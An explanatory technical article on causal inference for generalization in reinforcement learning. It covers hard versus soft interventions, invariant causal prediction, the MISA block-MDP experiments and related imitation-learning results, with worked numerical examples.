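# Training on several environments and testing by soft and hard interventions in reinforcement learning

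## Environments, interventions and spurious correlations

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers usually describe its task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes a state and takes an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and the process moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns to each state either an action or a probability for every action. The return is the sum of all rewards from the current step on, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

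The return can depend on variables that the current reward does not. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward. Predicting the return also requires their velocities, which affect where the cart and pole will be next. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle et al., 2020) uses this example to explain why a learner needs the causal ancestors of the reward, meaning the variables that influence it directly or through later states. Variables that influence neither present nor future reward are irrelevant, like the kitchen wallpaper for a robot that washes dishes.

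Irrelevant variables cause trouble because they can still predict the reward. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a well-known example from image recognition, in which a program learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the program can do well by recognizing the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. If the pictures come from two countries, with pasture behind 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other, the correlation between cows and green is strong in both but differs in strength, while the shape of a cow stays the same.

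Each country in this story is an environment, meaning one version of the data-generating process or task, which shares some mechanisms with the other versions and differs in the rest. Reinforcement learning researchers also use "environment" for everything outside the agent. The two uses are compatible if each version is its own Markov decision process. The link between cows and green is a spurious correlation, an association that helps prediction in the training environments but can vanish or reverse when an irrelevant variable's mechanism changes.

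### Structural causal models

Talk of mechanisms that change needs a more exact language, and this literature takes it largely from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model is a set of equations, each of which gives one variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Take a score S for a person's socio-economic status, with an average of zero, and an income I in thousands of dollars (the numbers are only for illustration):

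S = ε_S

I = 40 + 10·S + ε_I

The noise terms ε_S and ε_I are independent random inputs, one to each equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes Pearl's version of this term as a summary of all the influences that the model leaves out. For income, these might include luck or family connections.

The second equation implies that raising someone's status would raise their income, but that changing their income would not affect their status. Rearranging the equation to put S on the left would be valid algebra, but it would change this causal claim. Each equation stands for a separate mechanism, and the model assumes that one can change a mechanism without disturbing the others. An intervention replaces one or more equations and keeps the rest.

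Setting a variable is different from observing it. Falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings on storms, so a low reading is evidence that a storm is coming. Pushing the needle down by hand provides no such evidence, because the reading then no longer depends on the air pressure. In Pearl's notation, P(storm | reading = low) is high, while P(storm | do(reading = low)) is only the ordinary probability of a storm.

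Interventions provide a precise way to describe how environments differ. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023), a paper on learning policies from demonstrations, treats all environments as interventions on one structural causal model. Arjovsky and colleagues do the same for prediction problems. In their theory, Zhang and colleagues make the stricter assumption that each environment corresponds to an intervention on a single observed variable.

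### Hard and soft interventions

*Interventions and Causal Inference* (Eberhardt and Scheines, 2007) classifies interventions on a variable by whether the variable's original causes still affect it. The two main types are structural and parametric interventions, which most later papers call hard and soft, or perfect and imperfect.

A hard intervention sets a variable to a value, or draws it from a distribution, that ignores its usual causes. The example is a drug trial. Outside the trial, a patient's age A influences both the treatment T and the health outcome H, and the joint distribution splits into one factor for each variable:

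P(A, T, H) = P(A) · P(T | A) · P(H | A, T)

In the trial a coin decides who gets the drug, whatever the patient's age. The coin replaces the middle factor with a new distribution Q(T) in which age does not appear:

P(A) · Q(T) · P(H | A, T)

Randomising treatment removes the arrow from age to treatment and leaves the rest of the causal graph unchanged. This removes any correlation between treatment and outcome that was due to age. It also removes correlations due to common causes that nobody measured, which is the main appeal of randomised trials.

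A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes, or changes its noise term, and leaves the dependence in place. Here the example is income. Experimenters could in principle assign incomes at random, but the cost would be enormous, and it would be unethical to put someone on an income too small to live on. They could instead add 10,000 dollars a year to whatever each person earns already. Income then still depends on education, parents and status. With S for status, I for income and H for health, the original distribution is

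P(S, I, H) = P(S) · P(I | S) · P(H | S, I)

and the payment turns it into

P(S) · Q(I | S) · P(H | S, I)

The new factor still includes status, which also affects health, so part of the correlation between income and health still comes from status rather than money.

Eberhardt and Scheines place hard and soft interventions at opposite ends of a continuum. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) covers cases in between, since it allows a soft intervention to keep only some of a variable's original causes.

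Within the soft family, three forms recur. Turkoglu, Sethuraman and Fekri (2026), in *SCOUT*, a method for recovering causal graphs from experiments, shift the mean of the noise term, scale its variance, or change the parameters of the function that links a variable to its causes. *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* (2022) confines the word "soft" to changed coefficients with the noise left alone, whereas *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019), a reinforcement learning paper, speaks of "noise interventions" as a form of soft intervention. Applied to the income equation, the possibilities look like this:

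| Change | New equation for income | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted mean (10,000 dollars for everyone) | I = 40 + 10·S + (ε_I + 10) | soft |
| Changed variance | I = 40 + 10·S + 2·ε_I | soft |
| Changed coefficient | I = 40 + 5·S + ε_I | soft |
| Constant | I = 50 | hard |
| Random draw | I = 30 or 70, by the toss of a coin | hard |

The last row is easy to misread. Randomising a variable is a hard intervention, just as fixing it is, because neither the coin flip nor the constant depends on status. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) defines a hard intervention as the replacement of a variable's mechanism by any fixed distribution independent of the variable's causes. A constant is the case in which that distribution puts all its weight on one point. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024) calls the random draw a "stochastic hard intervention". A game that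 paints its background a random colour in every episode therefore intervenes hard on the background, while a game that adds a random tint to the colour the level would otherwise have had intervenes softly.

Whether an intervention sets a variable to a constant or draws it at random still matters for learning. A variable that stays constant throughout an environment cannot correlate with anything there, so a learner cannot discover its effects from that environment's data alone. Random draws vary the variable while still removing the influence of its original causes.

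Hard and soft interventions do not differ for a variable with no causes in the model, such as S above, because there is no dependence to cut. For other variables, neither type is simply more powerful. A drug trial, which is a hard intervention, shows what the treatment does, but its data do not show that age used to influence who got treated. A soft intervention keeps that influence in the data but offers weaker protection against hidden common causes. Eberhardt and Scheines, who also count how many experiments each type requires, doubt that one type is more informative than the other in any general sense.

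### Two meanings of "noise variable"

Papers in this field use "noise variable" for two different things, sometimes within a few pages. Zhang and colleagues use it in their problem setup for η, the part of the observation unrelated to the underlying task, and in describing their first experiment for the ε's, the random inputs in the equations for the state. Better names are "noise term" for ε and "irrelevant variable" for η.

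An experiment that "intervened on the noise" may have changed either a noise term or an irrelevant variable. Changing the noise term of the cart's velocity affects how the cart moves, and therefore the reward, while repainting the wall behind the cart affects neither. An irrelevant variable can also have causes, effects and a noise term of its own, and need not look random.

### Why one environment may not be enough

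Suppose a warehouse robot receives a reward R equal to the number K of parcels on its tray. A display on the wall copies the count, so that its reading is C = K. The display has no influence on the reward. Yet every rule of the form

predicted R = w·K + (1 − w)·C

is exactly right in this warehouse, for any weight w. With w = 1 the rule looks at the tray, with w = 0 only at the display, and no amount of further data from the same warehouse favours one over the other.

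Whether a second environment helps determine w depends on the intervention that produced it. Suppose the display in a second warehouse reads three too high, so C = K + 3. This is a soft intervention, because the display still depends on the number of parcels. The rule is now off by 3·(1 − w), so only w = 1 fits both warehouses. If the second warehouse instead has more parcels and its display shows the correct count, K and C rise together and every w fits as well as before.

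Reinforcement learning partly avoids the problem, because an agent that acts is already intervening. However, the agent can directly change only some of the variables. The robot can put a parcel on the tray and watch both numbers rise, but unless it can also change the display directly, it never sees one number change without the other.

Real data are seldom so exact, and noise can make matters worse by favouring the wrong variable. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with a cause X₁, a target Y and an effect X₂:

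X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Let σ² be 10. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables puts a weight of 1/11 on the cause, X₁, and 10/11 on the effect, X₂. Its mean squared error is about 0.9, against 10 for a prediction from X₁ alone, so someone with data from only this environment would have good reason to rely on X₂. At σ² = 20, the best weights change to 1/21 and 20/21. The weight in the regression on X₁ alone is 1 in both environments, which identifies X₁ as an invariant predictor, meaning that its relation to the target is the same in every environment under consideration. Pooling the two datasets discards this evidence, because a single fit to the pooled data still relies on X₂.

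Stable predictors are worth looking for because they can keep working under intervention. If a new environment sets X₂ to a million, the predictor with weights 1/11 and 10/11 misses by roughly 900,000, while the one that uses only X₁ is unaffected. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) state in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* that predictions from a causal model generally work as well under interventions as before, while predictions from a non-causal model can go badly wrong.

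Training on many environments does not guarantee that a learner will identify the relevant variables correctly. Zhang and colleagues describe an irrelevant variable that is fixed at the same value in every training environment. A learner that treats it as relevant passes every check that the training data allow, but its representation fails in a test environment that adds random noise to that value.

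### Out-of-sample and out-of-distribution error

Out-of-sample error is the error on fresh data from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution error is the error in environments that come from a different distribution. In the first warehouse, a rule that reads only the display has an out-of-sample error of zero, but its out-of-distribution error depends entirely on what someone does to the display.

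Common practice in machine learning measures how well a model generalizes to new samples from the same distribution, but not how well it generalizes to new environments. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling allows a clean out-of-sample test, but it discards the record of how the data change from writer to writer, which could expose a spurious correlation.

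A test in a new environment is out-of-distribution only if that environment comes from a different distribution than the training environments. *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* analyses a learner whose training and test interventions are drawn independently from one distribution over interventions, so the test environment may be new but still comes from the same distribution. The same is true of randomly generated game levels when some are held back for testing, and the experimenter would have to change the level generator to test out of distribution.

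How far to change it is a matter of choice. Arjovsky and colleagues take the worst case, and score a predictor f by its highest expected error R^e(f) over the set of all admissible environments:

R^OOD(f) = max R^e(f), over every environment e in the set

By this measure, the result depends heavily on which environments are in the set. Arjovsky and colleagues exclude any intervention that changes the expected value of the target given its direct causes, since no predictor could be expected to stay accurate under such a change. A fair test of an agent needs further conditions. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) points out that even an invariant predictor's error can differ between environments. It constructs a simple case in which the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, because it minimises error over the training environments, picks an invariant predictor that generalises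 worse out of distribution than another it could have chosen.

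## A three-variable decision process with soft training and hard test interventions

Each training environment adds substantial work in reinforcement learning, because the agent has to learn by acting in it. Zhang and colleagues point out that agents trained with standard methods can need many thousands of environments before they cope with a new one. In their 2020 paper, they try to use only two or three, by identifying the parts of the observation that matter and ignoring the rest. Their smallest experiment has three variables, three training environments with soft interventions, and a test with hard interventions. It is simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so changes how the result should be interpreted.

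### The block MDP

The environments in this work share a hidden core and differ in what the agent sees of it. Zhang and colleagues describe them with a block Markov decision process, or block MDP, a structure that Du and colleagues defined in 2019. It has six components:

- a finite set S of hidden states, which the agent cannot observe directly
- a finite set A of actions
- a set X of observations, possibly infinite
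- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for the next hidden state s′
- an emission function q(x | s), which gives the probability of each observation x in the hidden state s
- a reward function R

The word "block" refers to the condition that the emission function can produce each observation from only one hidden state. The observations therefore fall into separate blocks, one for each state. A dishwashing robot's camera may produce millions of images of the same arrangement of plates, but each image can come from only one arrangement. If an image could come from two, the robot could not always tell which state it was in, and its best estimate of the return would sometimes be wrong however much it learned.

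A family of block MDPs has one emission function per environment, and all its members share the other five components. Environment e produces the observation x = q_e(s, η), where η stands for the irrelevant variables. In the basic version, η takes a new random value at every step. Zhang and colleagues also allow a relaxed version in which η has its own dynamics. These dynamics may differ between environments and may depend on the hidden state, but η must never influence the hidden state or the reward. Lyle, one of the paper's two lead authors, gives the example of an irrelevant variable that copies the previous step's hidden state in the doctoral thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022).

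A policy that depends only on s works equally well in every member of the family. The learner therefore looks for a function φ that keeps the relevant part of an observation and discards the rest. A suitable φ is called a model-irrelevance state abstraction, which means that any two observations with the same value of φ have, for each action, the same expected reward and the same probabilities for the next value of φ. Zhang and colleagues call their methods for learning such a function MISA.

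### The linear system

The experiment uses three variables, with a prime for the value at the next step:

x1′ = x1 + ε1

x2′ = x2 + ε2

x3′ = x2 + ε3

Both x1 and x2 are random walks. The variable x3 is a noisy copy of the previous value of x2 and influences nothing, since it doesn't appear on the right-hand side of any equation. Lyle adds that the reward is a linear function of x1 and x2, which makes x3 irrelevant. The equations contain no action, so the experiment concerns prediction and doesn't show how an agent would behave.

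Zhang and colleagues train on three environments with soft interventions on the noise terms. They use the data to select two of the three variables, x1 and x2. They then fit one linear predictor to all three variables and another to x1 and x2 only. For the test, they set x3 to various values by hard intervention. The two-variable predictor has no generalization error at any of these values, while the three-variable predictor's error grows with x3.

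### Invariant causal prediction, step by step

The selection relies on invariant causal prediction, a procedure by Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen for finding the direct causes of a target variable. If an intervention changes other equations and leaves the target's own equation alone, then a regression of the target on its true causes should leave the same kind of residual, or prediction error, in every environment. The procedure has four steps:

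1. Choose a subset of the candidate variables and fit a single regression of the target on them, using the data from all environments together.
2. Compute the residuals and sort them by environment.
3. Reject the subset if the residuals differ between environments by more than chance would explain. causalicp, a Python implementation, compares their means with a t-test and their variances with an F-test.
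4. Repeat this for every subset, and return only the variables that belong to all the subsets that survived.

Taking the intersection in step 4 makes the procedure cautious. The set of true causes survives with high probability, and whenever it does, the intersection contains only true causes.

To run this on the linear system, suppose that the reward is r = x1 + x2 + ν, where ν is a little noise with the same distribution everywhere. Suppose also that each training environment quadruples the variance of one noise term, ε1 in the first, ε2 in the second and ε3 in the third. (These numbers are only for illustration.) With the reward as the target, the eight subsets fare as follows:

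| Variables in the regression | What the residual contains | Same in all three environments? |
|---|---|---|
| none | x1, x2 and ν | no |
| x1 | x2 and ν | no |
| x2 | x1 and ν | no |
| x3 | x1, part of x2, and ν | no |
| x1, x3 | part of x2, and ν | no |
| x2, x3 | x1 and ν | no |
| x1, x2 | ν | yes |
| x1, x2, x3 | ν | yes |

The subsets {x1, x2} and {x1, x2, x3} both pass. The full set passes because the regression gives x3 a weight of about zero, so including it does no harm in training. Taking the intersection of the two subsets removes x3.

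An ordinary prediction problem would end here, but to predict the return, Zhang and colleagues run the procedure again for each variable it has found, looking for the causes of that variable's next value. They add any new causes to the collection and stop when a pass finds none.

A small change to the example shows why this is necessary. Let the reward be x2 alone, and let x2′ = x2 + x1 + ε2. The first pass finds only x2. Two states with x2 = 0, one with x1 = 0 and the other with x1 = 5, give the same reward now, but their expected rewards at the next step are 0 and 5. An abstraction that kept only x2 would treat them as the same state. A second pass, with x2′ as the target, finds x1 and separates them. The final set of variables contains the causes of all its members, so no variable outside it can influence its future. This is the main step in the proof by Zhang and colleagues that the causal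 ancestors of the reward form a model-irrelevance abstraction.

In the linear system as Lyle describes it, x1 and x2 both affect the reward directly, so the first pass finds both and the experiment does not depend on the later passes, which would fail. With x2′ as the target, the correct regression leaves the residual ε2, whose variance differs in the second environment, so the test rejects the true cause and every other subset. If the second environment is left out, x2′ has the same distribution in the remaining two, so the test accepts the empty subset and the intersection of the accepted subsets is empty. In both cases, the pass fails to find that x2 causes x2′, which does no harm only because x2 is already in the collection.

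The method also has practical limits. The number of subsets doubles with each added variable, from 8 for three variables to over a million for twenty, and all the relationships must be linear. Each pass can produce errors, so Zhang and colleagues divide the permitted error rate by the number of variables. They also assume that, without any intervention, the components of the next state are independent given the current state. In Lyle's example of a violation, the same coin flip sets two variables at every step.

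### Interventions in the proofs and in the experiment

The experiment violates an assumption of the paper's proofs. In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues require that the environments differ only by interventions on variables that are not causal ancestors of the reward. Otherwise the hidden states follow different dynamics in different environments, and the environments no longer form a family of block MDPs. But ε1 and ε2 are the noise terms of x1 and x2, which are ancestors of the reward. Zhang and colleagues state that in such cases invariant causal prediction will still find the right variables, but these will not be a model-irrelevance abstraction for all the environments taken together. In the example, the same values of x1 and x2 lead to a wider spread of next values where ε2 has the larger variance.

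The standard procedure needs some of the interventions that the proofs exclude, and leaving them out here would have made the selection worse. If the training environments differed only in ε3, the reward would have the same distribution in all of them. The empty subset would then be accepted, and the procedure would return no variables.

Lyle's thesis resolves most of this by allowing interventions on the reward's ancestors in training environments, but only on irrelevant variables in test environments. The learner can use all the training data to find the causal variables, then learn the value of each state only in environments that belong to the block MDP family. Lyle gives the example of fixing the angle of a robot's joint, which provides useful information about the robot but also changes the returns the agent is trying to predict. Intervening only on the starting state would leave the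 dynamics unchanged, but would provide just one transition from the chosen value.

The thesis also mentions an alternative in which training includes a hard intervention on every irrelevant variable and none on the ancestors. The learner then keeps the largest set of variables with an invariant predictor instead of taking the intersection. In the linear system, this works only if the set must predict its own next values as well as the reward. If it had to predict only the reward, the largest set would include x3, because the full set has an invariant predictor that gives x3 a weight of zero. Requiring the set to predict its own next values excludes x3, because hard interventions replace the equation for x3′ in some environments and no set can then predict x3′ in the same way in all of them.

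Lyle also gives a counterexample in which an irrelevant variable, x_m, has the same value v throughout training. A test environment then adds the result of a coin flip, 0 or 1, to v. A next state with x_m = v has half the probability it had in training, because x_m equals v + 1 the other half of the time. No single set of transition probabilities can therefore be right in both environments for a representation that includes x_m.

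The same thing can happen to a linear predictor. If v = 1 and the correct prediction is 5 + x1, then 5·x_m + x1 is also correct throughout training. The second formula is off by 5 half of the time in the test.

### How the tester's choice sets the error

The paper's graph of the linear experiment shows error rising with the value of x3, and Zhang and colleagues explain that any nonzero weight on x3 leads to arbitrarily large error. The likely size of that weight depends on what the predictors are trained to predict, which the 2020 paper does not specify. Lyle's caption describes the error as Bellman error, the gap between the value predicted for a state and the reward plus the discounted value predicted for the next state. The calculation below assumes a simpler target, x2′. If the target had no noise, least squares would instead fit it exactly and give x3 a weight of zero.

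The correct prediction of x2′ is x2, so the true weight on x3 is zero and only sampling error can produce another value. The standard error of a regression weight is the square root of

(variance of the target's noise) / (number of samples × variance of the variable that the other variables do not explain)

Suppose all noise terms have variance 1 and there are 1,000 samples. Because x2 and x3 both equal the previous x2 plus separate noise, their difference is ε3 − ε2, which has variance 2. If x2 ranges widely, as random walks do, almost all of this variance remains after the regression controls for x2. The standard error is therefore about √(1/2,000), or 0.022.

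Because x2 and x3 move together in training, an error of w in the weight on x3 comes with an error of almost −w in the weight on x2, so the prediction is off by about w·(x3 − x2). In training, this adds an average of only 0.001 to the squared error, compared with an unavoidable 1 from ε2. With x2 near 0, a hard intervention that sets x3 to 10 adds about 0.05 to the squared error, while setting it to 100 adds about 5 and setting it to 1,000 adds about 500.

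The tester's choice of value for x3 determines whether the same predictor appears nearly perfect or useless. A soft test would hardly detect a problem, since quadrupling the variance of ε3 would raise the added error only from 0.001 to 0.0025. Increasing the training set to 100,000 samples would reduce the typical added error at x3 = 1,000 from 500 to 5. The experiment shows that a tiny estimation error becomes serious far outside the training range, which is a good reason to remove irrelevant variables. It does not show that the predictor had learned a false cue.

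The caption in the 2020 paper refers to spurious "uncorrelated" variables, but x3 on its own does correlate with x2′, because both contain an earlier value of x2. Once x2 is known, x3 adds no information about x2′.

A general bound in the paper points the same way. Let δ bound the error of a learned model in the training environment, and let L limit how sharply the dynamics change as the representation φ changes. Let W be the Wasserstein distance between the values of φ in training and in the test, meaning the average distance by which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Then

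expected error in the test ≤ δ + 2·L·W

If φ leaves out x3, an intervention on x3 does not change the distribution of φ, so W is zero. If φ includes x3, W grows with the value the tester chooses. Lyle's version of the theorem covers deterministic dynamics, so it applies to this noisy system only by analogy.

### A predictor that relies on a false cue

A real spurious dependence looks different. Suppose that a learner has to predict a hidden signal U with mean 0 and variance 100, and sees its true value only during training. It observes two noisy copies:

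A = U + noise with variance 1

B = U + noise with variance 0.25

The best linear prediction weights each copy in proportion to the inverse of its noise variance, which is 1 for A and 4 for B. The denominator also includes 1/100 for the signal's own variance:

weight on A = 1/(1 + 4 + 0.01) ≈ 0.2

weight on B = 4/(1 + 4 + 0.01) ≈ 0.8

The large weight on B is correct for the training environment, so more data from that environment would not correct it. But in a second environment where B's noise has variance 4, the best weight on B falls to 0.25/(1 + 0.25 + 0.01), or about 0.2. Changing the variance is a soft intervention on a noise term, like those in the training environments of Zhang and colleagues. A prediction from A alone has the same weight, 0.99, and the same mean squared error, also 0.99, in both environments.

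Dropping B has a price. In the first environment the error rises from 0.20 to 0.99, almost five times as much. Whether that is worth paying depends on what happens to B later:

| Environment | Squared error with weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Squared error with A alone |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| B shifted by 1 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| B's noise variance raised to 4 | 2.6 | 0.99 |
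| B fixed at 0 | 64 | 0.99 |

Shifting B by 1 moves the prediction by 0.8, which adds 0.64 to the squared error. The predictor that uses both copies is still the better of the two unless the shift exceeds about 1.1. Fixing B at 0 reduces this predictor to 0.2·A, which misses about 80% of the signal and has a squared error of about 64.

The value 0 is B's average in training, so it is not extreme. In the linear system, fixing x3 at its average would add only about 0.05, even if x2 had a variance of 100. A tester who wants to know whether a predictor relies on a variable should therefore fix that variable at an ordinary value, because at an extreme value a negligible weight can cause as much damage as real dependence.

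The example also shows how much invariance depends on the available environments. Neither A nor B causes U, and A is an invariant predictor only because neither environment changed A's noise. Standard invariant causal prediction would not select A, because U has the same distribution in both environments. The empty set is therefore also invariant, which makes the intersection of the invariant sets empty. Lyle's rule of taking the largest invariant set, however, would select A.

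### Background colours, camera angles and scaled copies

Most agents receive images or long lists of measurements, for which searching through subsets of variables is hopeless. For these cases Zhang and colleagues train neural networks. One encoder, φ, which all environments share, is supposed to extract the relevant part of the observation, and a separate encoder for each environment extracts the rest. The system predicts the next observation from both parts, and the reward from φ alone. A classifier meanwhile tries to guess from the output of φ which environment an observation came from, and φ learns to make that guess as uncertain as possible. The total loss is

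J = J_D + α_R·J_R − α_C·H

where J_D is the error in predicting the next observation, J_R the error in predicting the reward, H the classifier's uncertainty, and the two α's are adjustable weights.

The first test of this method uses Cheetah Run, a simulated running animal from the DeepMind Control suite. Zhang and colleagues gave two training environments and two evaluation environments random background colours, then measured the learned model's prediction error in the evaluation environments. Training on both colours with the invariance term gave a lower error than training on one, because data with a single colour cannot show that the background is irrelevant. Pooling the data from both colours without the invariance term also helped, but less. Invariant risk minimization, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, started with a much higher error that fell slowly, and was hard to tune.

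The evaluation colours were new but appear to come from the same random generator as the training colours, so this was not an out-of-distribution test.

In the second experiment, a policy that had learned Cheetah Run from joint positions and velocities provided examples of good actions. The learner had to predict these actions from images taken from two camera angles in training and a third in the test. Every method's test error rose during training, but it rose more slowly with MISA than with the alternatives, so MISA reduced the dependence on the camera angle without removing it.

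Only the last experiment trains an agent by reinforcement learning from start to finish. The agent must swing up and balance a pole on a cart. Zhang and colleagues added a copy of one state variable to the observation, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 in the test. They also added noise to the original variable but not to the copy, which made the agent more likely to rely on the copy. The test is soft because the copy still depends on the state and only the coefficient changes. MISA showed a much smaller gap between training and test performance than either the standard algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, trained on the combined data, or Soft Actor-Critic with invariant risk minimization.

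The standard algorithm also failed when the original variable had no noise, although two environments should be enough to keep a linear rule from using the copy. A rule that adds a times the original variable to b times the copy can be right at both factors, 1 and 2, only if b is zero. The identifier of the environment, which the observation also included, may explain the failure. A neural network can use it to take the copy as it is in one environment and halve it in the other. This fits the training data perfectly, but halving the copy in the test would give 1.5 times the true value. Whether the trained networks did this is unknown.

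According to Lyle, the full reinforcement learning loop is harder than the other tasks because the agent's policy determines which states it visits, and early in training these may differ between environments. If the pole mostly hangs down in one environment and stands up in the other, its angle helps to identify the environment, so the invariance term penalizes φ for keeping information that the agent needs. Interventions on the reward's ancestors would cause the same problem, so this method works best without them, whereas invariant causal prediction depends on them.

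### Imitation and later results

*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, by Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, applies similar ideas to learning from an expert's recorded actions, without access to rewards. The relevant variables are the causes of the expert's action, and the paper excludes interventions on them. The method again makes it hard to identify the environment from the shared representation. It adds penalties for information that this representation has in common with the environment-specific one, and for actions that would lead to states unlike those the expert visited.

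For three control tasks (Acrobot, CartPole and LunarLander), the researchers added copies of three state variables, scaled by factors of 1 and 2 in training. In testing, the factor was a random number between −1 and 1, so a copy could shrink almost to nothing or change sign. This is still a soft intervention unless the factor is exactly zero, but it is much harsher than tripling the copy. The method consistently outperformed the alternatives with 1 to 20 demonstrations from each training environment. The test change was milder in a fourth task, the video game BeamRider. The training images were rotated 10 degrees to the left or right and the test images were not rotated, so the test fell between the two training conditions.

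The study also used records of intensive-care patients, with 2,000 patient histories in each of three environments. The task was to imitate doctors' decisions about whether to put a patient on a ventilator. The researchers added 20 artificial variables that matched this decision with a probability of 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.8 in the test. Because the decision is yes or no, the association reverses in the test. The new method agreed with the doctors in 85.5% of test cases, and the best alternative in 79.4%. The alternatives all scored above 76%, so they cannot have relied on the artificial variables alone. The data cannot be used to estimate how patients would have fared under the learned policy.

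Adding invariant risk minimization to the existing imitation methods generally did not improve them on the control tasks and made training less stable. It raised the accuracy of simple behaviour cloning on the hospital data from 78.3% to 79.1%, but lowered the accuracy of the best alternative from 79.4% to 76.6%.

By 2022 the limits of these early results were clearer. Lyle notes in a thesis that invariant risk minimization needs extensive tuning and, according to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, often fails to find the invariances it was meant to. But Lyle also cites Raileanu and Fergus, who in 2021 used a form of invariance across environments to improve generalization in Procgen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels. Lyle describes the MISA experiments as a proof of concept that has not solved generalization to new environments, and suggests that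 later versions will need to better handle how an agent's data change as it learns.

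## How many interventions reveal the causes

Invariant causal prediction rarely returns a false cause, but it can miss some or all of the true ones. How many it finds depends on the interventions that produced the data. Peters and colleagues proved that certain sets of interventions are enough to find every direct cause of a target, and their proof shows what each intervention contributes.

### Conditions for finding every direct cause

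The theorem covers linear models with normally distributed noise, in which the learner observes all the variables. One environment must be free of interventions, and no intervention may act on the target Y. Given unlimited data, the procedure returns exactly the direct causes of Y under any one of these conditions:

- **Hard interventions:** for each variable other than Y, some environment fixes that variable alone, at a value different from its average in the undisturbed environment.
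- **Interventions on single noise terms:** for each variable other than Y, some environment changes that variable's noise term alone. It can multiply the noise by a factor A, provided that the average of A² is finite and not 1, or add a shift with a nonzero mean or a finite positive variance.
- **Simultaneous noise interventions:** one environment multiplies the noise terms of all variables other than Y, each by its own random factor from a continuous distribution.

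With ten candidate variables, the first two conditions call for eleven environments, while the third needs only two.

The proof begins by assuming that a subset passes the invariance test although it lacks one of the true causes. Its residual must then contain something besides Y's own noise:

residual = ε_Y + α₁·X₁ + α₂·X₂ + …

where at least one α is not zero. Among the variables with a nonzero α, there is always one, X_k, that influences none of the others. In the environment that fixes X_k at a value a, the term α_k·X_k becomes a constant and the other terms behave as before. The average residual changes by α_k times the difference between a and the usual average of X_k. This is not zero, so the subset fails the test after all.

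An intervention on the noise term of X_k works in nearly the same way. If one writes the whole residual as a sum of noise terms, ε_k enters only through X_k, with weight α_k. Multiplying ε_k by A therefore changes the variance of the residual by

α_k² · (average of A² − 1) · variance of ε_k

while a shift with a nonzero mean changes its average.

If all the noise terms change together, an increase in one could offset a decrease in another and leave the variance the same, so the proof uses the shape of the distribution instead. A normal variable multiplied by a factor that varies randomly is no longer normal, and Harald Cramér proved that a sum of independent parts is normal only if every part is. The residual is normal in the undisturbed environment, so its distribution must differ in the disturbed one.

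The rule against fixing a variable at its average looks like a technicality, but Peters and colleagues give an example in which the procedure fails without it:

X₂ = ε₂

X₃ = −X₂ + ε₃

Y = X₂ + X₃ + ε_Y

Let all the noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1. In the undisturbed environment, the two effects of X₂ cancel, which leaves Y = ε₃ + ε_Y. Fixing X₂ at 0 does not change Y. Fixing X₃ at 0 gives Y = ε₂ + ε_Y, which has the same distribution. The empty subset therefore passes in all three environments, so the procedure returns no causes, although Y has two.

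Fixing X₃ at 1 raises the average of Y to 1, so the empty subset fails. Fixing X₂ at 1 still has no effect on Y, but it rules out the subset containing only X₃. This intervention moves the average of X₃ to −1, and the regression of Y on X₃ has a slope of 1/2 in the undisturbed environment, so the average residual rises from 0 to 0.5. Fixing a variable at its average is a good way to test a finished predictor, but the average is the one value that the theorem excludes for finding causes.

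The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and much weaker ones are often enough. Peters and colleagues also prove that a single intervention, hard or on a noise term, can reveal all the direct causes if it acts on a direct cause that all the others influence and that influences none of them. The coefficients must also not be so finely tuned that effects cancel. In the example, X₃ is such a cause, and fixing it at 1 identifies both direct causes even though X₂'s effects cancel.

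Other interventions contribute less. Intervening on an effect of Y only rules out that effect as a cause, and intervening on a variable unrelated to all the others does not help. With unlimited data, though, adding an environment never shrinks the set of causes that the procedure can identify.

The procedure is conservative, so it can miss true causes when data are limited. Peters and colleagues compared it with six other methods in 100 simulated scenarios, with 1,000 datasets each. It kept the rate of false selections at or below the intended 5%, while every other method reached 40% or more in at least one scenario. But it was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 scenarios, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method that assumes the noise is not normally distributed.

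### Predicting the effects of deleting yeast genes

Peters and colleagues also tried the procedure on measurements of gene activity in yeast. The data covered 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. Deleting a gene is a hard intervention, because it stops the gene's activity regardless of what its usual regulators do.

The ordinary samples formed one training environment, and a pool of deletion strains formed the other. To keep each deletion out of the data used to predict its effect, the researchers divided the strains into three groups and trained only on the two that did not contain it. They also left out any strain that lacked the target gene, because deleting that gene is an intervention on Y.

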